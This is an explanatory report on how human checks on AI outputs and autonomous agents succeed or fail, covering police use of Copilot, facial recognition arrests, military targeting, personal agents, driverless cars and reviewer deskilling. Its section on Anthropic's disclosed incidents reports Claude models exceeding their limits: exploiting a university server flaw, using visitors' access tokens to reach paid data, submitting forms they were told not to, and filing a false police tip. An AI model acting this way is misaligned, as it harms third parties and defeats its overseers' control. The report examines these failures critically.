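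The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. McMahon's order to reverse the cancellations applies while the appeal is pending. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, urged grantees to keep filing the paperwork to get their grants back and gave the deadline as 13 July.

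### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting supporters in the ground. Three weeks earlier, West Midlands Police had recommended a ban on visiting supporters to the city's safety advisory group, which advises on the safety of public events. The group's chair then advised Aston Villa to give the visitors no tickets.

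The decision caused a national row, and the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to look into it. In January, the chief inspector gave his preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), after his team had gathered about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. He found that a police report to the group described a match between Maccabi and West Ham on 9 November 2023 that never took place. Someone at the force told the inspectors that the reference to the match came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

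Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the invented match as helping to justify the ban, but the group gave its advice on 16 October, and the match appeared in a written report dated 24 October. The police didn't mention it in their spoken briefings before the advice, so it can't have persuaded the group at that stage. It could still have influenced the police commanders, since Cooke believes the report's errors were already in their minds when they chose their recommendation. It could also have mattered later, because the group's chair had asked for the report so that the group could consider the whole question afresh after heavy public criticism of the first decision.

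Copilot's match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. The report claimed that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200. It also said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person who went into a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown in.

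Cooke concluded that the force had shown *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. Together, the errors about Amsterdam made the visiting fans look more dangerous than the evidence suggested. The force also spoke only to the Dutch police, and not to forces in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and with less trouble, according to the Home Secretary's statement to Parliament (published by Westminster Brief). Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part, and he accepted that the police had other reasons for concern, including the likelihood of large protests.

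This differs from automation bias, because the commanders accepted exaggerated claims from other sources as readily as the one from Copilot. By the time the invented match reached them, it may have looked like any other line in a police report, with nothing marking it as AI output that needed checking.

The force didn't fully use the means it had to check such material. Some of the information in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Anyone who looked up Maccabi's past fixtures would have found the mistake in minutes.

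AI may have contributed more than Cooke's letter suggests. In February, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee published their report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) says the MPs had seen confidential evidence that Copilot was behind more of the force's inaccurate claims. LBC reports that they also said the force had failed to carry out "even basic due diligence". Because the evidence about Copilot is confidential, the public can't tell how many of the exaggerations began with Copilot and how many with police officers.

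### What the police told Parliament

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors, and then MPs on 6 January 2026, that his force had not used AI to prepare the report. He blamed a Google search, according to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a record of a later House of Commons debate. He then wrote to the MPs to admit that the match had come from Copilot, and apologised. MPs also heard in the debate that the force had been considering using AI at the time but had not yet authorised it.

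Some press accounts went further than the evidence. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) reports that Cooke found Guildford had compiled the AI material himself, but Cooke's letter contains no such finding. The force apologised for its mistakes and emphasised that Cooke had found no deliberate distortion.

Guildford has since left the force. In August, the police complaints watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him along with a senior officer and a member of staff for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. It suspects that Guildford failed to make sure the report was sound. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

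A register of approved AI systems would not have listed this use of Copilot, because nobody had approved it. James Arrowsmith, a lawyer whom Jacques quotes, warns that AI enters workplaces unnoticed through search engines and browser add-ons that employees already use at home.

Approving a tool doesn't determine how people use it, either. Derbyshire's police force authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, and banned staff from entering operational or personal data. The IOPC (2026) separately announced that it was investigating a Derbyshire detective who had allegedly used AI to assess risks, write policy decisions and justify them, and had entered sensitive case data. If the allegations are true, the detective was using a drafting tool to help make decisions, and anyone reading the case file would have seen only the detective's name.

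### Arrests after a wrong facial recognition match

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of driving licence or arrest photos. It returns the people who look most similar, and can do so even if the culprit isn't in the database. The result is therefore a lead to investigate, and a poor one on its own. In 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used nothing else.

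That year, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to blurry security footage. A security contractor, who had seen the footage but not the theft itself, then picked him out of a set of photos. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody before the case was dropped. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a match or a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

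The rule on line-ups matters because a witness's choice isn't independent of the software's match. The software selects people who resemble the culprit, and a witness who then chooses the same person may be noticing the same resemblance. The line-up can therefore appear to confirm a mistaken match.

The New York Times reported a similar case in August 2025. New York police had arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a facial recognition search matched him and the victim picked him out of a photo line-up. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The police department said it never arrests people based solely on facial recognition. That may be true here, because officers also had the victim's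 identification, but it doesn't address the criticism that the identification depended on the match.

In January 2025, the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. In most of these cases, officers could probably have ruled the person out with ordinary police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos. The newspaper also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. The software may have been right about many of those people, but the police had not done the work that would have revealed a mistake.

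The arrests and the dropped charges are well documented, but police forces dispute the cause and tend to blame poor detective work rather than facial recognition. Both explanations can be correct, since careless detective work does more damage when the software has matched a lookalike. The number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than eight, because police and prosecutors don't always tell defendants that facial recognition was used to identify them.

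### AI and military targeting

Public evidence about military targeting is weaker still, because armies keep their targeting records secret. The best-known reports concern *Lavender*, a system that Israel's military allegedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely each person was to be a militant, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

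Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, often only to confirm that the person was a man. They said that the army had checked a sample by hand and knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also alleged that commanders had allowed strikes that might kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant targeted.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts disagree about what the system did and how people used it. A database that lists people with a rating beside each name can work as a target list if analysts have 20 seconds per name. Without the army's records, outsiders cannot establish how long analysts usually took.

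These figures imply that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people only if the sample was representative and both numbers come from the same period and the same threshold. The reports don't establish how many of the people on the list the army attacked, so this total would be little help in estimating deaths.

In 2025 the Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. An intelligence officer told its reporters that machine translation from Arabic had produced mistakes, and that the system had treated a list of high-school students sitting exams as evidence against people in Gaza. He said he had caught the mistake with the list himself. The military replied that AI helps its analysts find targets, but that analysts examine each one independently and consult senior officers. Microsoft said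 in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it can't see what customers do on their own servers.

The United States has been more open about using AI in war. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that a military AI system had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that they used AI to sort large amounts of data. He said people would always make the final decision about what to strike.

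Officials in both countries therefore give similar assurances that a person decides. The Israeli officers didn't deny that, but they alleged that the person had too little time, and too little reason to object, for the decision to mean much. An army could answer the allegation by publishing how often its analysts reject AI-proposed targets and how long they take to decide, but neither country has released those figures.

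### How a check fails, and how often

Details of a case can show why a check failed, which matters because different failures need different remedies. McDonald could already spot bad explanations but lacked the power to act, so training him to spot them would not have helped. West Midlands Police had the power to remove the invented match but let the report bypass the people responsible for validating it. In Detroit, the contractor who picked out Robert Williams had only the footage that the software had already used. The override rate could be close to zero in all three places, so it would not show which problem to fix.

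Individual cases can't establish how often checks fail. Turning the eight wrongful arrests into a rate would require the total number of arrests American police have made after facial recognition matches. If that total were 1,000, eight would be just under 1% of it, and if it were 100,000, eight would be less than one in 10,000. Either rate would also leave out an unknown number of mistakes that haven't become public.

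The cases that become public are also unusual. The humanities grants involved large organisations that could afford a long lawsuit, and the police report drew attention because someone leaked it to the press during a national argument. A person who pleads guilty to a minor offence after a false match may never learn that software picked him out. Checks that work are even less likely to become public, and the exam list in Gaza is known only because the officer who caught it spoke to a reporter.

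Underreliance on AI rarely appears in court rulings, inquiries or press investigations. If a detective dismisses a correct match and the culprit goes free, nobody has grounds to sue, and an inquiry is unlikely. Someone who read only these sources would conclude that people nearly always trust AI too much, but judges and caseworkers in the field studies often made results worse by overruling it.

It is also hard to tell from a single case whether AI made things worse. Witnesses picked out innocent people long before facial recognition existed, and several of the errors in the West Midlands report may have been unrelated to Copilot.

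The humanities case comes closest to allowing a count, because the court record includes a spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answer for each grant. Comparing the spreadsheet with the final lists would show how often DOGE cancelled a grant after a yes and how often after a no. But the result would describe only two officials over about three weeks, and they had wanted to cancel most of the grants from the start.

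## AI systems that act without approval of each step

ChatGPT's verdicts on humanities grants had no effect until Fox pasted them into a spreadsheet and DOGE sent out the notices. An AI agent could have sent the notices itself. The user sets a goal and some limits, the agent chooses and carries out the steps, and the user sees the results afterwards, if at all.

OpenAI sells personal agents called "dots". Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes one of the company's examples, in which a dot found that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared an invoice and sent it once the user approved. The user judged only the last step. If the dot had missed a second unbilled article, the user would not have been asked about it.

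When an agent needs no approval, there is no acceptance rate to measure, so researchers have to rely on what happens later, such as how often someone undoes the agent's work or is harmed by it. Small errors are also more likely to add up. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole task will come out right only about 82% of the time. Agents often notice and repair their own mistakes, so the real figure may be higher, but some of the worst incidents below began when an agent tried to get around a problem.

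### Code that fewer people read

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites a securities filing. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

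The 90% figure measures authorship, so it doesn't show how much of the code a person read before it went into use. But nobody can read 45 times as much code as carefully as before, so either people now review it much more lightly or software does much of the checking.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that makes customer support software. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Other things changed over the same months,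 and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5.

The number of people reviewing the changes grew much more slowly than the number of changes.

| Share of all proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
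| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes roughly tripled. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65.

Despite this, the share of changes that undid an earlier one, known as the revert rate, fell slightly. Developers also did not seem to follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse. Code that immediately breaks a product tends to get noticed and removed, so a large amount of it would have raised the revert rate.

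A stable revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear. A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides to remove the change instead of writing a fix on top of it. The rate therefore doesn't include security holes that no attacker has found yet, or working code that nobody understands well enough to modify. When output is growing quickly, many changes are also too new for their faults to have appeared. And if fewer people read the code, fewer are in a position to notice its faults.

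The rate also doesn't show whether human review was worth having. Human reviewers may have caught few of the faults that lead to reverts, so removing them made little difference. Or AI reviewers may have caught those faults instead, or the code may have improved enough to offset the loss of human review. To find out, a company could choose at random which changes get a human reviewer, then track faults in both groups for a year or more.

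### Agents that browse, send and buy

A software company can at least count reverts. Public evidence on personal agents consists mostly of user numbers and descriptions of safeguards.

Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and a quarter of them used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The most common use was shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. These figures come from Meta's chief executive and don't include how many purchases people returned or regretted. But DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*.

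Muse asks for permission before it buys anything or handles sensitive personal data, but works alone on tasks like planning meals and organising the day (Meta's head of AI, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks*). OpenAI's dots, which launched on 29 September, each have their own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Their limits are more elaborate than Muse's. Built-in rules determine when a dot acts alone and when it asks, and users can add their own.

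An OpenAI dot can look for useful things to do without being asked, but during this "proactive research" its tools can only read connected sources and save private notes. They can't send messages, edit content in other apps or control a browser, and users can't switch this restriction off, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*.

OpenAI has already had to adjust how often its dots agents ask for permission. An OpenAI manager, Alexander Embiricos, said users had criticised the cautious early settings because the agent asked constantly (Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026)). On 2 December, when OpenAI extended dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, it said they had become less likely to ask for permission they already had, but still checked before important actions (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots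 AI Agent to New Users* (2026)). Fewer requests could make people safer as well as less annoyed, since someone who gets 30 a day may stop reading them. But the agent must then judge whether an old permission covers a new situation.

Spending money still takes a separate approval. Since November, some American subscribers have been able to let a dot pay through ChatGPT Wallet, but they must confirm each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026)). Financial Express reports that OpenAI plans to let people set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, a reviewer says she would tell a dot explicitly that a $100 budget for a coffee maker is a limit and not an instruction to buy one. Her advice suggests that a dot might otherwise treat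 a budget as permission to buy.

A fingerprint proves who approved a purchase, which is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't prove that the person checked anything. Even a careful buyer sees only the item and price that the agent found, and can't choose a cheaper offer that the agent missed. The border agents who rely on alerts from a surveillance tower have the same problem. Shopping also raises a possible conflict of interest, because Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. If the fee affected which shops Muse suggested, the approval screen might not show it.

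### Driverless cars

No one can approve each step a driverless taxi takes. The passenger chooses a destination, and the software decides when and how to steer and brake. Waymo, the largest American operator, provides more than half a million rides a week.

Driving also has the best outcome data of the three areas. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company did this analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Still, its estimate of the human crash rate would have to be more than five times the true rate for its cars to be no safer.

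The same Fortune article describes a failure that this figure doesn't capture. Several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which had no fix yet.

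Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they added nothing to the crash count, although a car driving into a work zone could easily have killed someone. A very low average crash rate mostly reflects ordinary driving and can't show that the software copes with rare situations. The suspension was therefore a proportionate response. It withdrew permission where the cars had shown a specific weakness, while Waymo continued to operate on city streets.

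### Forms that Claude should not have submitted

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. It did so while Anthropic was testing its models or its staff were using them. The company describes most of these actions as a kind of persistence, in which Claude can't finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

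In one test, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It then found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used the flaw to run its own commands there and finish the calculation. In two other cases, Claude Mythos 5 got public data normally available only for a fee by using access tokens that websites give to visitors' browsers. These details come from Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

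In other cases, Claude failed to apply limits correctly. Anthropic had told a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted anyway, several times, because it expected another confirmation page. An instruction to stop before the last step protects people only if the agent can tell which step is last. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it accidentally closed the copy. Claude models also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, and officials didn't process any of them (The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg).

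The best-known case began on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. Haiku wrote that it might have information and that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. Haiku's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

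The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic, which built Haiku and was running it as part of a test, discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nine days later, on 7 October, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable.

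Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has identified so far as minimal. That seems right, but in Philadelphia the police website's spam check prevented harm, not any safeguard of Anthropic's. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models. The cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because there is no total number of actions to compare them with. Claude's tasks in the tests were also odder than those most customers would set.

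### When errors show and who pays for them

| Area | How soon an error shows | Whether anyone can undo it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | At once if the product breaks, but perhaps years later for a security hole | Usually, though not data that has already leaked | The company and its customers |
| Purchases | When the order or the bill arrives | Often, through a return or a disputed payment | Mostly the user |
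| Messages | When someone replies, if they do | No | The user and the recipient |
| Driving | At once in a crash, but a near miss may go unnoticed | Not an injury | Passengers and other road users |
| Forms on other people's websites | Possibly never | Sometimes, once someone finds the error | The website's owner and anyone named in the form |

Purchases are the most favourable case for letting an AI agent act without approval of each step. The person who chose to delegate pays for any mistake, usually finds out within days and can often get the money back. If an agent keeps buying the wrong things, its user will probably stop using it, so the agent's maker has a good reason to improve it.

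That pressure is much weaker when the harm falls on other people. A user may be satisfied with an agent that completes a task by sending a false form to a public office, and may never learn about the form. Other road users don't choose Waymo either, but crashes leave injuries and damage that are hard to hide, and a regulator can act on them. The Philadelphia police had no such evidence to alert them, and could have received any number of false tips without learning that an AI model had written them.

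### The argument over removing approval

The case for letting agents act alone is strongest where measured results are good. Waymo's record suggests that requiring a human driver in every car to maintain control would lead to more injuries if those drivers were about average. Approval can also do harm in less dramatic ways. The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it, and most of the judges and Swedish caseworkers in the field studies did no better than the algorithms they could overrule.

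Requiring approval doesn't guarantee scrutiny. After output rose at the software company, the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those silent approvals may have followed careful reading. Others probably delayed the code without making it safer, and may have given managers the false impression that somebody had checked it.

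Many decisions have no bad outcome that can be counted the way injury crashes can. Nobody can count the good humanities projects that a government should have funded, and an insurer seldom learns what happened to a patient who gave up after being refused coverage. Without such a measure, an organisation that removes approval can't tell whether its results have become worse. Removing approval may also remove the evidence the organisation does have, since a reviewer's objections are often the only record that anyone thought an output was wrong.

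Reliable figures can also measure the wrong thing. Counts of reverted code changes miss security holes, and counts of injury crashes leave out near misses, so a company that relied on either count alone could conclude too early that its system was safe. Defenders of autonomy can fairly answer that human work has the same gaps. Nobody has a complete count of the security holes that human programmers leave, and it would be unreasonable to demand perfect data only for AI systems.

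Neither argument supports a single rule for everything an agent does. OpenAI lets dots read without asking but requires approval to spend money through ChatGPT Wallet, so the need for approval roughly follows how much harm a mistake could do. He and colleagues suggest that companies decide in advance which code changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Both approaches reserve people's attention for the steps where it is most useful, but somebody has to identify those steps beforehand and can miss some, as Anthropic's testers did with a tip form.

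Checking a random sample of actions afterwards would help with mistakes that nobody predicted, because it doesn't depend on knowing where to look. The sample has to be large, though. If someone carefully checked 1,000 randomly chosen actions and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Muse has 2.5 million daily users, so if it took just one action a day for each of them, that rate would mean 7,500 mistakes a day. That might be tolerable for purchases that people can return, but not for messages to the police.

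## Loss of skill and errors shared across institutions

An organisation can estimate how often its AI makes mistakes by checking a sample of the outputs, but it can't tell from that sample whether its checkers are getting worse at their jobs or whether other organisations' systems are making the same mistakes about the same people.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, and a higher share is associated with better cancer prevention. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

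Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off at random from day to day. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, yet their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The margin of error puts the fall between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

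A change in workload or patients is more plausible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. It isn't clear that the doctors were busier overall, because the extra patients filled time previously used for screening. But the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking for growths, so they couldn't check whether anyone was rushing.

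The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the earlier and later patients could still differ in other ways.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they started using it. The software may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, but the same pattern would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The fall was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so some of it may be a return to normal after an unusually good three months.

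*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI had made clinicians less skilled. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), looked for this effect and did not find it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Mori worked on both studies.

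| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures count examinations that found an adenoma, while the Norwegian figures count those that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The less experienced Norwegian doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who started with the lowest rates did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's average.

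The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and people who get little from a tool may never depend on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors.

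*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI went on to do better colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the Polish result "contested". Aviation has a longer record, and the paper reports that cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to track the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those skills are closer to the ones a person needs to review an AI output.

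### Noticing errors and working without help

Reviewers need to notice when their AI tool is wrong, even if most will seldom have to work without it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises experiments on how repeated use affects that ability. People relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

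In the accuracy formula, w, the acceptance rate for wrong outputs, would therefore rise with use even if the tool stayed the same. An agency that tested its reviewers in their first week would overestimate how many errors they would catch a year later. Spatola's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it can't show how large the change might be.

The closest experiments from 2026 remove the AI rather than make it give wrong answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that would give them the answer if they asked, and others worked alone. After about a dozen problems, the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more.

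In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had always worked alone solved 74%. This gap is too large because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems. That removed weak participants from the group without AI, while the chatbot helped other weak participants meet the cutoff. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third, on reading comprehension, chatbot users scored 76% and the others scored 89%.

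Most of the damage in the second experiment was among people who said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. Nobody's pay depended on being right, and the test came immediately afterwards, so the results may show a brief drop in effort more than a lasting loss of ability.

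Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a similar experiment with 704 people and found no significant harm. Those who had practised fractions with an AI got 62% right on their own, compared with 65% of those who had practised without one. This is weak evidence against the result of Liu and colleagues, because the margin of error includes a gap as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The assistant Maier and Schwabe's team used was also different, in that it gave guidance by default and a full answer only on explicit request, which fewer than 40% of its users ever made.

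Between problems, some participants in Maier and colleagues' experiment also saw messages about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. These participants asked for fewer complete answers and did better on the final test. Awarding points for using less help had no clear effect on either. Such messages may therefore be enough to protect people's skills without taking the AI away, at least in a short exercise.

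Longer studies are harder to interpret. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge over a month whether news items were real. Discussing an item with an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average. Their accuracy on new items, judged alone straight after these discussions, was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. But Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that the study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain the fall. Accuracy before each week's discussions did not clearly change.

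Trattner also describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. After they adopted AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. This is what one would expect if AI were doing the homework, though the students weren't randomly assigned to use it. Karny and colleagues found that, in a different kind of task, people performed better with AI and no worse after losing access to it.

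The evidence so far suggests that people who let AI do the part of a task they need to practise tend to do worse alone soon afterwards. It doesn't support the broader claim that AI makes people less skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this claim is hard to test because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of everyday use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. This lack of evidence is a particular problem for beginners, who may never acquire skills that their senior colleagues already have but are at risk of losing.

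### Five employers and one tool

Loss of skill at one institution would matter less if another reliably caught its mistakes. For example, a person whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but this protects them only if the second employer doesn't make the same mistake.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same tool and therefore make the same errors, the chance is 1 in 10.

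If 100,000 suitable people apply to all five employers and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, there will be about 50,000 wrongful rejections. About one person will be rejected by all five if the employers' errors are independent, compared with 10,000 if the employers share a tool that makes the same errors for each of them. An audit of any one employer would find the same error rate in both cases.

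Using different tools helps only if they don't share a flaw. For example, all five employers' tools might wrongly reject the same 5% of suitable applicants, perhaps because they all misread gaps in employment, while their other errors are independent. Each tool would still have an error rate of 10%, but the chance that all five reject a suitable applicant would be just over 1 in 20, almost entirely because of the shared flaw.

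Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the theory in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still produce worse results overall than independent evaluators who are individually less accurate. When employers evaluate applicants independently, a good applicant whom one employer underrates is still likely to impress another, but if they all use a rule that underrates her, no one hires her and the employers lose out too.

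However, Peng and Garg argue that applicants as a group can gain from monoculture. If employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, they will hire roughly as many people whichever tool they use. When they share a tool, the applicants it rates highly get several offers and can choose the job they like best. This does not help someone the tool wrongly marks down, so applicants can do better on average while a few are seriously harmed.

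### How often language models make the same mistakes

Employers that buy from different AI companies may still get overlapping errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

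Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's models may make more similar mistakes than the ones in the study.

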